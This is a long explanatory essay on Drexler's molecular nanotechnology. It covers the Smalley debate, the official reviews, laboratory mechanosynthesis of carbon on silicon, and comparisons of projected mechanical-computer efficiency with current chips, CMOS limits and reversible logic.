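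Positioning can supply the 31 kT difference when the risk is a reaction at the wrong place. If the tip has a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, slightly more than Drexler's logic rod, pushing it sideways by 0.16 nanometre takes 128 zJ, or 31 kT. That distance is about the length of a carbon–carbon bond, so a stiff arm could keep a tool from reacting with an atom one bond length from its target.

Positional control gives much less protection against the wrong reaction at the right place. The fragment might bond in the wrong arrangement, take a hydrogen atom from the surface or pull part of the tool away with it. Smalley's last letter was about this problem and contains his best argument. He wrote that a robot arm controls only a few directions of movement, while the course of a reaction depends on the movements of many atoms at once. Pushing two molecules together will produce some reaction,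 but usually not the desired one. He thought the tool would need a large, carefully shaped group of atoms around the reacting molecules, much like an enzyme, and that this would need a liquid.

Drexler had already agreed with part of this. He wrote in his letter that groups of atoms fixed beside the reactive site could reproduce the effects of a solvent or a catalyst. If the wrong product still formed, the designer would change the molecules, their positions or the intended product. This approach is sensible, but it works only if enough good combinations exist. Smalley replied that the list would be "very, very short". He did not estimate its length, and Drexler gave no list, referring readers to *Nanosystems* for the analysis.

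The variety of ordinary chemistry, which Drexler cited, is weak evidence on this point. Chemists can discard unwanted products, so they often consider a reaction that goes wrong 1 per cent of the time very good, but that error rate is ten billion times higher than Drexler's target. Still, a short list of reliable reactions does not imply that mechanosynthesis is impossible. A few reliable reactions for building with carbon and hydrogen might be enough to make a computer, though not a machine that makes almost anything.

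Smalley still concluded that assemblers could not work, and he took Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as implicit agreement. Drexler had not agreed, but he had offered only an outline of how self-assembled machines might gain limited control over reactions and then build better machines. For errors and breakdowns, he pointed to computers, noise margins and redundant parts, which would help a factory once it existed.

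Smalley ended the exchange by describing essays by Houston schoolchildren, many of them worried about self-replicating robots, and told Drexler that he and the people around him had "scared our children". Drexler's own 1986 book had warned that replicating assemblers could threaten life on Earth, but by 1992 his technical proposal was a factory of specialised machines, none of which could copy itself alone. He feared that denying that such manufacturing was possible would leave the United States unprepared. He twice asked for an independent scientific review, a request Smalley's letters did not address.

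### The reviews of 2004 and 2006

In Britain, the Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), a joint report with the Royal Academy of Engineering, covered the whole field. It identified many benefits, called for public debate, and made recommendations on regulation. The immediate need it identified was for research into how nanoparticles affect health and the environment, which has no bearing on whether mechanosynthesis works.

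The US review came closer to what Drexler wanted, but by an indirect route. A law of December 2003 ordered a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine to place them. An earlier version had called for a study of molecular manufacturing. The Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT* quotes Mark Modzelewski, of that trade group, who explained the change to a journalist by saying that neither the "legitimate scientific community" nor Congress had any interest in Drexler's "futuristic sci-fi notions". Drexler's supporters disagreed. The New Atlantis (2004) argued that politicians thought they were paying for molecular manufacturing, and that nobody had sustained a scientific case against it.

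The National Research Council committee's report, *A Matter of Size* (2006), quickly answered the question in the law. It found that self-assembly was certainly feasible for making materials such as semi-permeable membranes and simple devices such as medical sensors. But simple self-assembly has no way to correct mistakes, so the chance of a serious error grows with the number of parts until almost no complex product works. The committee therefore also considered the broader question of whether factories could build complex systems with molecular precision.

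It wrote that such a factory would need a very low error rate, very high speed and near-perfect energy efficiency to make large objects. Drexler's reference processor shows why error rate and speed matter. It has the mass of about 6.5 billion carbon atoms, so building it would take some 3.3 billion steps if each step added two atoms.

| Error rate per step | Expected errors per processor |
|---|---|
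| 1 in 10^12 | 0.003 |
| 1 in 10^9 | 3 |
| 1 in 10^6 | 3,300 |

A single arm working at a million steps a second would finish the processor in just under an hour, but at one step a second it would take a century. Energy efficiency looks less critical than speed. If each step wasted the energy needed to break a carbon–carbon bond, making a kilogram of product would use about 4 kilowatt-hours, not counting the energy to run the machinery.

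Citing *Nanosystems*, the committee acknowledged that there were technical arguments for reaching all three goals and that they used accepted scientific knowledge. It found them hard to evaluate because many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated in the laboratory. It compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets and to studies of "space elevators" that rely on materials nobody has made. Computer models could show that a structure would be stable, but not how to build it. The arguments did not yet amount to a research plan.

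The committee concluded that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency that such systems might eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It also could not reliably predict the best route to them, or therefore how complex and perfect the products could be. Unlike Smalley, the committee did not find a physical barrier to building with atomic precision, and it thought lithography might reach atomic dimensions in about 40 years if the smallest features kept halving every five. Unlike Drexler, it did not accept that calculation alone had established what a molecular factory could do. The estimates for finished nanocomputers could therefore be correct even though nobody could say whether a factory would ever produce such machines.

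The committee advised researchers to look for directions that biochemists were not already pursuing, identify the basic experiments on which the long-term goals depend, and run proof-of-principle studies that would be useful in their own right. It said funding should go to investigators who can produce experimental demonstrations that link to the theoretical models. That advice is sound because measuring error rates for particular reactions could narrow the disagreement over selectivity.

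Congress had also asked whether self-replicating machines and the use of nanotechnology in artificial intelligence needed standards or guidelines. The committee judged it premature and speculative to assess futuristic topics such as artificial intelligence.

### The roadmap and the money

Drexler's allies had meanwhile begun writing a research plan. According to *Foresight Nanotech Institute Launches Nanotechnology Roadmap* (2005), the institute started the project with Battelle, a large non-profit research organisation, using a first grant of $250,000 from the Waitt Family Foundation. Over 70 scientists, theorists and business people contributed, and three US national laboratories hosted the meetings. The institute's *Nanotechnology Roadmap* (2007) came out in January 2008, as Peterson (2008) announced in *Nanotechnology Roadmap for Atomically Precise Manufacturing Now Available*.

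The roadmap set out research paths towards atomically precise manufacturing in several disciplines, including chemical synthesis, fabrication and computer modelling. The Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology roadmap for atomically-precise manufacturing* quotes Paul Burrows of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, who wrote that the roadmap aimed to close a "vision gap" by suggesting incremental steps from existing methods to large-scale production. It therefore partly supplied the research plan that the committee had found missing.

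The roadmap was not an independent assessment, however. Drexler sat on its steering committee and was chief technical adviser to Nanorex, one of its sponsors. The document states that its contents are the authors' personal opinions and projections. The steering committee also included prominent chemists who worked on other things, among them Stoddart, whose group had helped to make the rotaxane memory. Thomas Theis of IBM, a member of the 2006 review committee, also supported the roadmap. In comments published by the Foresight Institute, he called it a good complement to the chip industry's own roadmap. Supporting the research agenda did not commit any of them to Drexler's estimates of speed or error rates.

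Federal agencies reported spending about $1.1 billion on nanotechnology in 2005, more than 4,000 times the roadmap's first grant. The Congressional Research Service's *Nanotechnology* puts total appropriations from the launch of the national initiative in 2000 to fiscal year 2016 at about $21.8 billion. That total covers research on matter at any scale from roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, so it gives almost no indication of how much support molecular manufacturing received. Neither the 2006 review nor the roadmap seems to have led to a large programme devoted to molecular manufacturing, although the US Department of Energy held a workshop on atomically precise manufacturing in August 2015.

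No official body appears to have repeated the 2006 assessment since. The National Academies' *Triennial Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2016) has a chapter on nanomanufacturing, but it uses that word in a broader sense. It lists research needs from a 2007 government report, including combining the directed assembly of molecules or particles with conventional top-down methods of shaping materials.

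## Building by placing atoms: what laboratories have done

In his thesis, Drexler projected that mature molecular machinery would carry out an assembly step every microsecond, with fewer than one error in 10^12 steps. For a crude first device, built around an atomic force microscope, he projected about one step a second and one error in 100,000 steps. Researchers have moved single atoms since 1989, so their results can be compared with both projections.

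### Xenon, silicon and tin

Most of this work uses the scanning tunnelling microscope (STM), which holds a fine tip within about a nanometre of a surface and measures the current that tunnels across the gap. The current falls steeply as the gap widens, so scanning the tip produces a map of the surface. The same tip can also push or pull atoms.

In a 1990 paper, Donald Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM described using a scanning tunneling microscope to drag 35 xenon atoms across a nickel surface at 4 kelvin to spell the company's initials. This reportedly took 22 hours, or about 38 minutes per atom. The experiment showed that a machine can position single atoms, but it involved almost no chemistry because xenon hardly bonds to anything.

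Mechanosynthesis requires breaking and forming strong bonds. In 2003 Noriaki Oyabu, Seizo Morita and colleagues in Japan pressed the tip of an atomic force microscope onto a chosen atom in a silicon surface at 78 kelvin and removed it. They also put a single atom back into a vacancy, and they applied no voltage, so mechanical force alone drove the reaction. In 2008 the group swapped atoms between tip and surface at room temperature, and wrote "Si" with 12 silicon atoms in a layer of tin. This took about an hour and a half, or 7 to 8 minutes per atom. Each swap replaced one atom of the layer with another, so the method did not build upwards. It also depended on tips whose exact atomic structure the team did not control.

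### Removing hydrogen

A silicon surface exposed to hydrogen gas takes up one hydrogen atom per surface silicon atom, which makes it unreactive. In the 1990s Joseph Lyding's group at the University of Illinois used the current from an STM tip to knock off selected hydrogen atoms. Each removal leaves a silicon atom with an unpaired electron, called a dangling bond, which readily reacts.

Researchers then let in a gas whose molecules stick only at those places. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) note in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* that this has produced quantum gates and transistors that work with a single dopant atom. However, the gas molecules arrive in random orientations, and atomically precise placement has worked for only a few elements, including phosphorus and arsenic. The method is not mechanosynthesis in Drexler's sense,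 because electrons break the bond.

In 2017 Taleana Huff, Robert Wolkow and colleagues at the University of Alberta picked up a hydrogen atom on a tip and pressed it onto a dangling bond, where it stayed. They called this "atomic white-out" because it lets an operator replace a hydrogen atom removed from the wrong place.

### The Phoenix–Moriarty letters

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, uses probe microscopes to move atoms. In 2004 he began a long correspondence with Chris Phoenix, co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which urged governments to prepare for molecular manufacturing. Moriarty objected to inferring a general method of manufacture from one reaction on one surface. Unlike Smalley, he did not claim that the chemistry was impossible, since people in his own field had already done some of it. He wanted proposals detailed enough to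 test, covering how to make the tip, how to check its structure and how to keep a half-built part from rearranging itself. Phoenix argued that a machine could build a great deal by repeating a small set of reactions many times.

This exchange led to experiments, unlike the one between Smalley and Drexler. In 2008 a British research council awarded Moriarty about £1.67 million to test mechanosynthesis, including reactions on diamond that Freitas and Merkle had proposed. In 2011 his group reported using force alone, at about 5 kelvin, to flip pairs of silicon atoms between two stable tilts. Each pair is a mechanical switch two atoms wide. The project does not appear to have built anything out of diamond.

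### Turning the microscope round

Moriarty was right to worry about the tip, because the last few atoms on an ordinary STM tip end up there largely by chance. CBN Nano Technologies, which holds the patents on Merkle's links and joints, found a way around this problem. Barrera and colleagues work there, and their co-authors include Merkle and Freitas.

A silicon pyramid ending in a flat, clean terrace tens of nanometres across replaced the sharp tip. The surface facing it carries scattered upright molecules. Each molecule has a rigid cage containing a germanium atom, three legs that bond to the surface, and a head of two carbon atoms capped with iodine. As the pyramid moves over a molecule, the molecule acts as the tip and produces an image of the terrace. The molecules also serve as tools for building the product, which grows on the terrace. When one is spent, the operator can move to a fresh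 molecule and image the same site again.

The first reaction removed a hydrogen atom at 4.4 kelvin. The operator raised the voltage to remove the iodine cap and expose a reactive carbon atom, aligned that carbon with the target hydrogen, and set the voltage to zero. The two surfaces then moved together and apart repeatedly, 50 picometres closer each time, with a new image after each approach. This worked in 27 of 28 trials. The team calculated that the hydrogen atom is about 2 electronvolts lower in energy on the carbon, which is 77 kT even at room temperature. A barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts holds the hydrogen in place until the surfaces are close enough for the barrier to vanish.

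### Placing and joining carbon

In May 2026, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues reported in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* that the same kind of molecule could also deposit its two carbon atoms, a unit they call C2. They worked in five steps at 4 kelvin.

1. Voltage pulses remove two hydrogen atoms from the terrace, leaving dangling bonds on either side of a trough between two rows of silicon atoms.
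2. A higher voltage strips the iodine from a molecule.
3. With the voltage at zero, the carbon head approaches the site until one of its atoms bonds to silicon.
4. As the surfaces separate, the bond between carbon and germanium breaks, and the C2 unit stays behind.
5. The unit tips over and bonds to the second silicon atom, so that it bridges the trough.

By repeating the transfer, the team placed nine C2 units in an X, using 18 carbon atoms in all. They then aimed a fresh tool at a C2 unit already in place. The new carbon bonded to the old, forming a chain of four carbon atoms (C4) that nobody had reported on silicon before. Building two of these chains side by side took four transfers.

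| Step | Successes | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Place one C2 unit | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one of the two to C4 | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other to C4 | 27 of 32 | 84% |

Multiplying the four yields gives a 70 per cent chance of completing both chains without a failure. Of the 351 attempts, 24 failed. In nine of them, the tool took a hydrogen atom from a neighbouring site instead of depositing its carbon. Eleven gave odd results that did not recur. Most of the remaining four produced the same wrong carbon structure during work on the second chain, where the first chain is in the way.

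Cowie and colleagues identified the products from images that broadly match simulated ones. The simulated image of C4 has a dark line that the real one lacks, which they attribute to limited resolution. The identification of C4 is therefore good but less secure than that of C2. Several of the same researchers have also made C2 on silicon by a different route, from acetylene and ethylene. C2 and C4 both survived days of imaging.

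The choice of site mattered as much as the choice of tool. The same kind of transfer gives a wide range of products on bare silicon, without the hydrogen coating and the prepared pair of dangling bonds. *Teaching Atoms to Bond*, an online summary of another CBN preprint, describes that work, in which researchers also removed silicon atoms from the surface.

### A microscope that runs itself

Cowie and colleagues report yields but not speeds. Their procedure cannot be fast, because every placement takes repeated approaches with an image after each one. A better measure of speed comes from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, where an STM arranged 37 molecules in about 900 moves over 25 hours, according to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026). Techno-Science reports that the molecules were carbon monoxide on copper.

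One program finds the molecules in each image. A second chooses the current, voltage and speed for each push, and learns by trial and error from a score that is highest when the molecule reaches its target. The researchers trained this second program on earlier data before it continued learning at the microscope, according to their preprint, *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (2025). The finished pattern made electrons in the copper surface behave like those in graphene, a one-atom-thick sheet of carbon, which confirmed that the molecules were in the right places.

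NIST, the US standards institute, had already automated this kind of work, building structures from single atoms and molecules on copper without human intervention. The newer process still needs a person to repair the tip when it becomes unstable. The molecules only slide across the copper, as Eigler's xenon did on nickel, and form no bonds with one another.

The run averaged one move every 100 seconds, although a single push takes about a minute. Each molecule needed about 24 moves, so placing one took 41 minutes. That is slightly slower than IBM's 38 minutes per atom in 1989, but most of the run needed no operator.

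### How long a processor would take

Building Drexler's reference processor would take about 3.3 billion steps at two atoms per step. The table generously assumes that every move or placement at Oak Ridge's speeds could form a bond.

| Pace | Time per step | Time for one processor |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler's mature system | 1 microsecond | 55 minutes |
| Drexler's first device | 1 second | 105 years |
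| Oak Ridge, per move | 100 seconds | 10,000 years |
| Oak Ridge, per finished placement | 41 minutes | 250,000 years |

The mature system is 10^8 times faster than Oak Ridge when counting moves and 2.4 × 10^9 times faster when counting finished placements. Drexler's first device is only 100 to 2,400 times faster than Oak Ridge. Building a processor at the carbon experiments' failure rate of 6.8 per cent would involve about 230 million failed steps. Drexler's first device would make 33,000 errors, and the mature system would probably make none.

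The missing chemical steps have advanced more than the others. In 2008, Freitas and Merkle proposed 65 reaction sequences that use nine tools to build diamond and similar structures. Their list partly answers Smalley's complaint that any such list would be very short. The main tools remove a hydrogen atom, add one, or place a pair of carbon atoms. Experimenters have now done all three mechanically on silicon, at a few kelvin.

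Nobody appears to have done any of them on diamond. Each atom inside a diamond bonds to four others, so building it means closing rings and stacking layers, whereas the C4 chains are single strands. The tools also have limited reach, because an upright molecule sticks out only about a third of a nanometre in the images and cannot get much further than that below the product's highest point. It can cover an area at most 100 nanometres across, a quarter of the processor's width.

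Calculations do not yet reliably predict which reactions will work. Cowie and colleagues calculated that carbon bonds more strongly to germanium than to silicon, by 0.06 electronvolt, so the carbon should tend to stay on the tool. In practice it nearly always came off. The calculated difference is only 2.4 kT at room temperature, so the reaction may be much less reliable there than at 4 kelvin.

Speed depends mainly on size. A microscope's scanner is large enough to see and resonates at some thousands of cycles a second, so it cannot make a million controlled movements a second, however good its software. Drexler's figure of one microsecond per movement assumes an arm about 100 nanometres long, made of roughly 4 million atoms. Building one such arm would take more than six years at 100 seconds for every two atoms, or 23 days at one second. The arm is therefore a more sensible first goal than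 the processor. Using many microscopes at once would also help, but matching the 55 minutes would take 100 million of them.

Error correction has barely begun. A failed step is harmless if the machine detects and undoes it, and at a failure rate of 6.8 per cent, repairing every failure would add less than a tenth to the number of placements. At present the only general check is to take another image, which is far too slow for a machine that works in microseconds. An operator can replace a missing hydrogen atom, but Cowie and colleagues do not demonstrate a way to remove a carbon unit that has bonded in the wrong place. Heating the pyramid to 1,200 °C restores a clean terrace, and Barrera and colleagues have done this at least a dozen times with one chip, but it destroys whatever is on the terrace.

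Low error rates are also impractical to verify on slow machines. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a reaction fails less than once in 100,000 steps takes about 300,000 steps without a failure, or nearly a year at 100 seconds per step. The same test for one failure in 10^12 steps would take more than nine million years.

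## The projections against real chips

Transistors have had 35 years to improve since Drexler compared them with interlocks in his 1991 thesis. The best experimental transistors of the time switched in 10 picoseconds, used about 100 attojoules (aJ) per switching and covered about 10^6 square nanometres. An interlock would take 100 picoseconds but cover only about 4 square nanometres. Drexler estimated that it would use less than a millionth as much energy per switching as those transistors, and less than a billionth as much as the chips of the day, which used CMOS, the standard way of building logic from complementary pairs of silicon transistors.

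Rod logic was thus the slower technology from the start, and Drexler expected the fastest future devices to be electronic. His energy ratios are also somewhat too high. At the corrected loss of 0.13 zJ per interlock, rod logic's energy advantage is about 770,000-fold over the experimental transistors and probably around 10^8-fold over ordinary chips.

### The transistor since 1991

NVIDIA's H100, an AI processor introduced in 2022, is a convenient reference point because researchers have analysed it closely. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) lists it as having 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, or about 10,200 square nanometres per transistor. NVIDIA's newer Rubin chip has 336 billion transistors, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors* (2026). Wccftech (2025) describes it as two dies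 of the largest size that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. That limit is 858 square millimetres per die, so Rubin uses at most about 5,100 square nanometres per transistor.

The area per transistor has therefore shrunk about 200-fold since Drexler's comparison, but the interlock is still about 1,300 times smaller. Rods also stack in three dimensions, whereas a chip has essentially one layer of transistors. Drexler's entire reference processor, with its million interlocks, would cover the area of 31 Rubin transistors.

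At 700 watts and 1.83 gigahertz, the H100 uses 380 nanojoules per clock cycle. Typically about a tenth of a chip's transistors switch in each cycle, so each switching uses about 48 attojoules, including the wires. Mass-produced chips therefore use about half the energy per switching that Drexler gave for the best laboratory devices of 1991. The interlock's advantage has fallen to a factor of about 370,000.

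Clock speeds have risen much less. A transistor switches far faster than a rod, but the H100's clock is only about twice as fast as that of Drexler's processor, because a signal has to pass through many gates and the wires between them in each cycle. Clock speeds levelled off more than a decade before Frank wrote in 2018, and manufacturers added more processor cores instead. He also warned of "dark silicon", the part of a chip that has to stay idle because the cooling system cannot remove any more heat. The H100 gives off about 86 watts per square centimetre, and Drexler's branching coolant pipes would have to remove more than a hundred times as much.

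### Operations per joule

Chip makers quote performance for numbers of different lengths. Scientific computing generally uses 64-bit floating-point numbers (FP64), while neural networks can use 16, 8 or even 4 bits. Arithmetic on shorter numbers needs far fewer gates, so a chip's quoted efficiency varies greatly with the length used.

NVIDIA gives the totals for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin chips, or 2,500 watts per chip. Dividing the total operations per second by the site's power gives operations per joule for the whole installation.

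| Number format | Operations per second, whole site | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, sparse | 2 × 10^21 | 2 × 10^13 |
| 4-bit, dense | 1.4 × 10^21 | 1.4 × 10^13 |
| 8-bit | 7 × 10^20 | 7 × 10^12 |
| 16-bit | 1.6 × 10^20 | 1.6 × 10^12 |
| 64-bit (from the figure per chip) | 1.3 × 10^18 | 1.3 × 10^10 |

A sparse figure counts operations the chip can skip because one of the numbers is zero, so the dense figure is the better measure of work done. All of these figures are the maker's peak rates, and real programs run slower.

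The Green500 list, published by TOP500 (2026), ranks supercomputers by their measured energy efficiency on HPL, a benchmark that solves a large system of linear equations with 64-bit numbers. The French machine KAIROS led the June 2026 list with 73.3 billion operations per second per watt, or 7.3 × 10^10 per joule. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that KAIROS kept the lead in November, and Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) adds that none of the ten most efficient machines changed position. KAIROS uses older NVIDIA chips than Rubin but does more than five times as many 64-bit operations per joule as a Rubin site could, because Rubin devotes so much of its hardware to shorter numbers.

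### Converting to a common unit

Comparing these figures with Drexler's instructions requires converting them all into gate operations.

Ho and colleagues use as their model a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers with 16 AND gates, 4 half-adders, which add two bits, and 8 full adders, which also add a carry. Each AND gate takes 2 NAND gates, each half-adder 5 and each full adder 9, for a total of 124. A neural network adds the product to a running total, which takes another 288 NAND gates if the total has 32 bits. The multiplication and addition count as two operations, so each takes about 200 gate operations on average.

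Real chips need much more than this for control and moving numbers around. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it performs per cycle. A multiplier's size grows roughly with the square of the length of its numbers, so a 4-bit operation would need about a sixteenth as many transistors, or 9,250, which is enough for 2,300 NAND gates of four transistors each. A round figure of 2,000 gate operations per 4-bit operation therefore covers the arithmetic and a tenfold overhead.

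In rod logic, a two-input NAND gate uses two interlocks, so a 4-bit operation takes about 4,000 interlocks. The recalculated reference processor uses 174 aJ to run a million interlocks for one cycle, registers included, so the operation uses 0.7 aJ. Merkle's links, at 3.9 × 10^-26 joule per gate, would use 7.8 × 10^-23 joule. Rubin uses 71,000 aJ for the same operation.

| Machine | 4-bit operations per joule | Multiple of Rubin |
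|---|---|---|
| Rubin site, dense | 1.4 × 10^13 | 1 |
| Rod logic, with losses 1,000 times Drexler's | 1.7 × 10^15 | 120 |
| Rod logic, recalculated | 1.4 × 10^18 | 10^5 |
| Links and joints, with a drive as good as a microscope arm (Q of 10,000) | 6 × 10^18 | 5 × 10^5 |
| Links and joints, joint friction only | 1.3 × 10^22 | 9 × 10^8 |

The best current chips are five orders of magnitude less energy-efficient than rod logic, and nearly nine less than the headline figure for link-and-joint logic. Dividing the published numbers directly gives a smaller gap for rod logic, because Drexler's 1.7 × 10^16 instructions per joule is 1,200 times Rubin's 4-bit figure, or about three orders of magnitude. This understates the gap because each of Drexler's instructions uses a million interlocks, enough for 250 of Rubin's operations.

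KAIROS is a fairer direct comparison, because multiplying two 64-bit floating-point numbers takes around 30,000 gate operations and would occupy a good part of Drexler's processor. Drexler's figure is 230,000 times that of KAIROS, or 78,000 times with the recalculated loss, so the gap is again about five orders of magnitude. The links' 10^21 FLOPS per watt is 10 orders of magnitude above KAIROS. However, the chip figures are for working computers, including memory and communications, while the mechanical figures cover little more than logic.

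### Why moving data costs more than arithmetic

A wire on a chip acts as a capacitor, and changing the bit it carries requires charging or discharging its whole length. This takes ½CV² of energy, where C is the capacitance and V the voltage. Shrinking a transistor reduces the energy it needs, but a wire's capacitance stays at about 2 picofarads per centimetre however thin the wire is. Chips also have more transistors to connect than they used to, and a modern chip contains kilometres of wire. Ho and colleagues cite a 2004 finding that wires accounted for about half of the energy used in switching, and think wires probably account for most of it now.

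They also collected typical energy costs, given here in femtojoules (1 fJ is 1,000 aJ).

| Action | Energy |
|---|---|
| Switching a CMOS gate | 0.1 to 100 fJ |
| One 16-bit floating-point operation | about 150 fJ |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 600 fJ |
| Sending one bit off the chip | 1,000 to 10,000 fJ |
| Reading one bit from DRAM, the usual main memory | about 5,000 fJ |

Fetching a 16-bit number from main memory therefore uses as much energy as about 530 operations on it. Designers respond by keeping numbers close to the arithmetic units and reusing them. Each second, Rubin can read 19.2 terabytes from its memory, or 3.8 × 10^13 4-bit numbers, and perform 3.5 × 10^16 dense 4-bit operations, so it reaches its peak rate only if a program uses each number it fetches about 900 times. Even then, at 5,000 fJ per bit, running the memory at full speed would take about 770 watts, nearly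 a third of the chip's share of the site's power.

A mechanical computer would use much less energy than an electronic one to move a bit a short distance. Drexler's example rod uses about 2 zJ to carry a bit along its 66 nanometres and return. Charging a wire of the same length to 0.7 volt takes 3,200 zJ. A chain of 150,000 such rods could carry the bit a centimetre using a third of a femtojoule, compared with 490 fJ for a wire. But the rods would have to move one after another, so the trip would take 15 microseconds, or more than 12,000 clock cycles.

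Electrical links would remove the delay but use much more energy. Sending one bit one centimetre by wire takes 490 fJ, as much energy as about 2,800 instructions on the recalculated processor. If every instruction sent one bit that far, the machine would manage 2 × 10^12 instructions per joule, fewer than the number of 4-bit operations Rubin performs per joule. Drexler's efficiency figure therefore holds only if the processors keep their own data and seldom communicate. Training a large neural network on today's hardware is far from meeting that condition, because it involves constant traffic between chips.

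### How much further CMOS can go

Ho and colleagues, two of whose affiliations were the research group Epoch and MIT, also estimated the highest efficiency that ordinary CMOS could reach. They expressed the energy of a 4-bit operation as

energy = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

The first term is the heat from switching N transistors, and the second is the heat from charging N wires of average length L. They gave a range for each quantity.

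| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Q, heat per transistor switching | 30 to 1,000 zJ |
| N, switchings (and wires charged) per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| C, wire capacitance per centimetre | 0.2 to 2 pF |
| L, average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nm |
| V, supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V |

The lowest value of Q is about ten times the Landauer limit, because a switch that barely meets the limit would make constant errors. The voltage has a similar lower limit. In theory a transistor can still switch at 36 millivolts, but it would then carry only about four times as much current when on as when off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel the savings. Leakage, the current that flows through transistors that are off, was negligible in the calculation.

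Drawing values at random from these ranges gave a typical limit of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, uncertain by about a factor of five in either direction. They put this at about 207 times the efficiency of the H100. The limit is about 340 times Rubin's efficiency on dense 4-bit operations. GPU efficiency has doubled roughly every 2.7 years, and at that rate chips would reach the limit in about 23 years.

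The limit is optimistic in one respect, because it counts only the short wires inside the arithmetic unit and ignores traffic to memory. It does not cover reversible circuits, analogue computing, carbon nanotubes or designs that compute inside the memory.

Rod logic, at 1.4 × 10^18, would be about 300 times better than this limit. If its losses are 100 times Drexler's estimate, the advantage falls to about 4, and at 1,000 times, the upper end of what critics have suggested, the best possible CMOS would be better. The comparison is slightly biased against rod logic, because Ho and colleagues allow for leaner circuits than today's chips have, which would also help a mechanical computer.

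Greater efficiency also saves less money than these ratios suggest. Ho and colleagues note that an H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023 and would use around $3,000 of electricity in five years. A machine with the same price that needed no power would have cut the buyer's costs by about a tenth. To save much more, nanocomputers would have to be cheap to make, which depends on the manufacturing method rather than the logic.

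### Reversible electronics

Frank argues that no irreversible technology can be much better than the final generation of CMOS, because every such device has to discard the energy of a signal large enough to stand out from thermal noise. On this view, rod logic's advantage over future chips comes mostly from recovering its energy, which electronic circuits can also do.

Fredkin and Toffoli proposed one way, using inductors (coils that store energy in a magnetic field) to pass packets of charge back and forth between capacitors. Groups at Caltech, the University of Southern California, Rutgers and Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto developed the idea into adiabatic circuits, which transfer charge gradually. An ordinary gate connects a capacitor abruptly to the full supply voltage and loses ½CV², whatever the resistance R of the connection. If the supply instead rises steadily over a time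 T, much longer than RC, the loss is about

CV² × RC/T

With R at 10 kilohms and C at 1 femtofarad, RC is 10 picoseconds. Raising the voltage over 1 nanosecond loses a hundredth of CV², which is one-fiftieth of the loss from an abrupt connection. The rest of the energy returns to the supply when the voltage falls.

As in rod logic, the order of events matters as well as the speed. A transistor must not switch on while there is a voltage across it, or charge will rush through and lose its energy. It also should not switch off while current is flowing. Frank found that most published "adiabatic" designs break the rules for fully adiabatic operation and so waste far more energy than they need to.

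At MIT, Saed Younis first showed that adiabatic circuits could carry out any sequence of reversible logic. Frank, Carlin Vieri and others there then designed whole reversible processors, but none became a product. CMOS also has a limit that rods do not share, because transistors leak current. A slower circuit leaks for longer in each operation, so slowing it beyond some point increases the total energy loss.

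The other difficulty, as with Merkle's links, is the supply that delivers the energy and takes it back. Vaire Computing, a start-up that Frank joined, reported in 2025 that a test chip made with an ordinary 22-nanometre process had recovered energy from its logic through a resonant supply on the same chip. Its results amount to recovering less than half of the energy, which cuts consumption by a factor of less than two. That is far below the more than 95 per cent recovery that Drexler's rods require, though it was measured on a manufactured chip.

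Superconducting circuits have come much closer to the ideal. The quantum flux parametron, a relative of the parametric quantron, represents a bit by the direction of a current in a superconducting loop. A clock current drives it much as the clock drives Merkle's buckling-spring logic. Nobuyuki Yoshikawa's group at Yokohama National University measured a loss of about 10 zJ per gate in 2013. The group's later four-bit prototype processor had more than 20,000 Josephson junctions, the superconducting counterpart of transistors, and lost about 1.4 zJ per junction at 5 gigahertz and 4.2 kelvin.

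That is 35 times the Landauer limit at that temperature. An ideal refrigerator would raise the total to about 100 zJ. A practical one might need 1,000 units of work for each unit of heat, which would raise the total to about 1.4 aJ, still about a thirtieth of the 48 aJ that a transistor in the H100 uses.

The device also allows a rare comparison between a projection of this kind and hardware. In 1989 Merkle quoted a loss of 0.001 zJ for the parametric quantron at one nanosecond per switching. The Yokohama junctions lose 1,400 times as much, and slowing them to that speed would cut the loss perhaps tenfold, leaving a gap of roughly a hundredfold. A similar shortfall in rod logic would leave it only slightly ahead of the best that ordinary CMOS might achieve.

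## How the estimates entered arguments about superintelligence

Writers on artificial intelligence mostly quoted Drexler's figures to show what physics allows. When they predicted dates, they usually relied on the steady improvement of ordinary chips. Both kinds of claim support the idea of superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 1998 as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. The two kinds of claim need different evidence. Writers also often repeated the figures from earlier texts without the conditions attached to them.

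### A million times faster

Two years before his paper on rod logic, Drexler estimated in *Engines of Creation* that a brain-like electronic machine could think about a million times faster than a person. The estimate does not depend on rods. Nerve signals travel at under 100 metres per second, and electrical signals travel about a million times faster. Electronic switches are faster than synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, by an even larger factor. Drexler called the comparison crude. At the estimated speed, the machine would do a year's thinking in 32 seconds.

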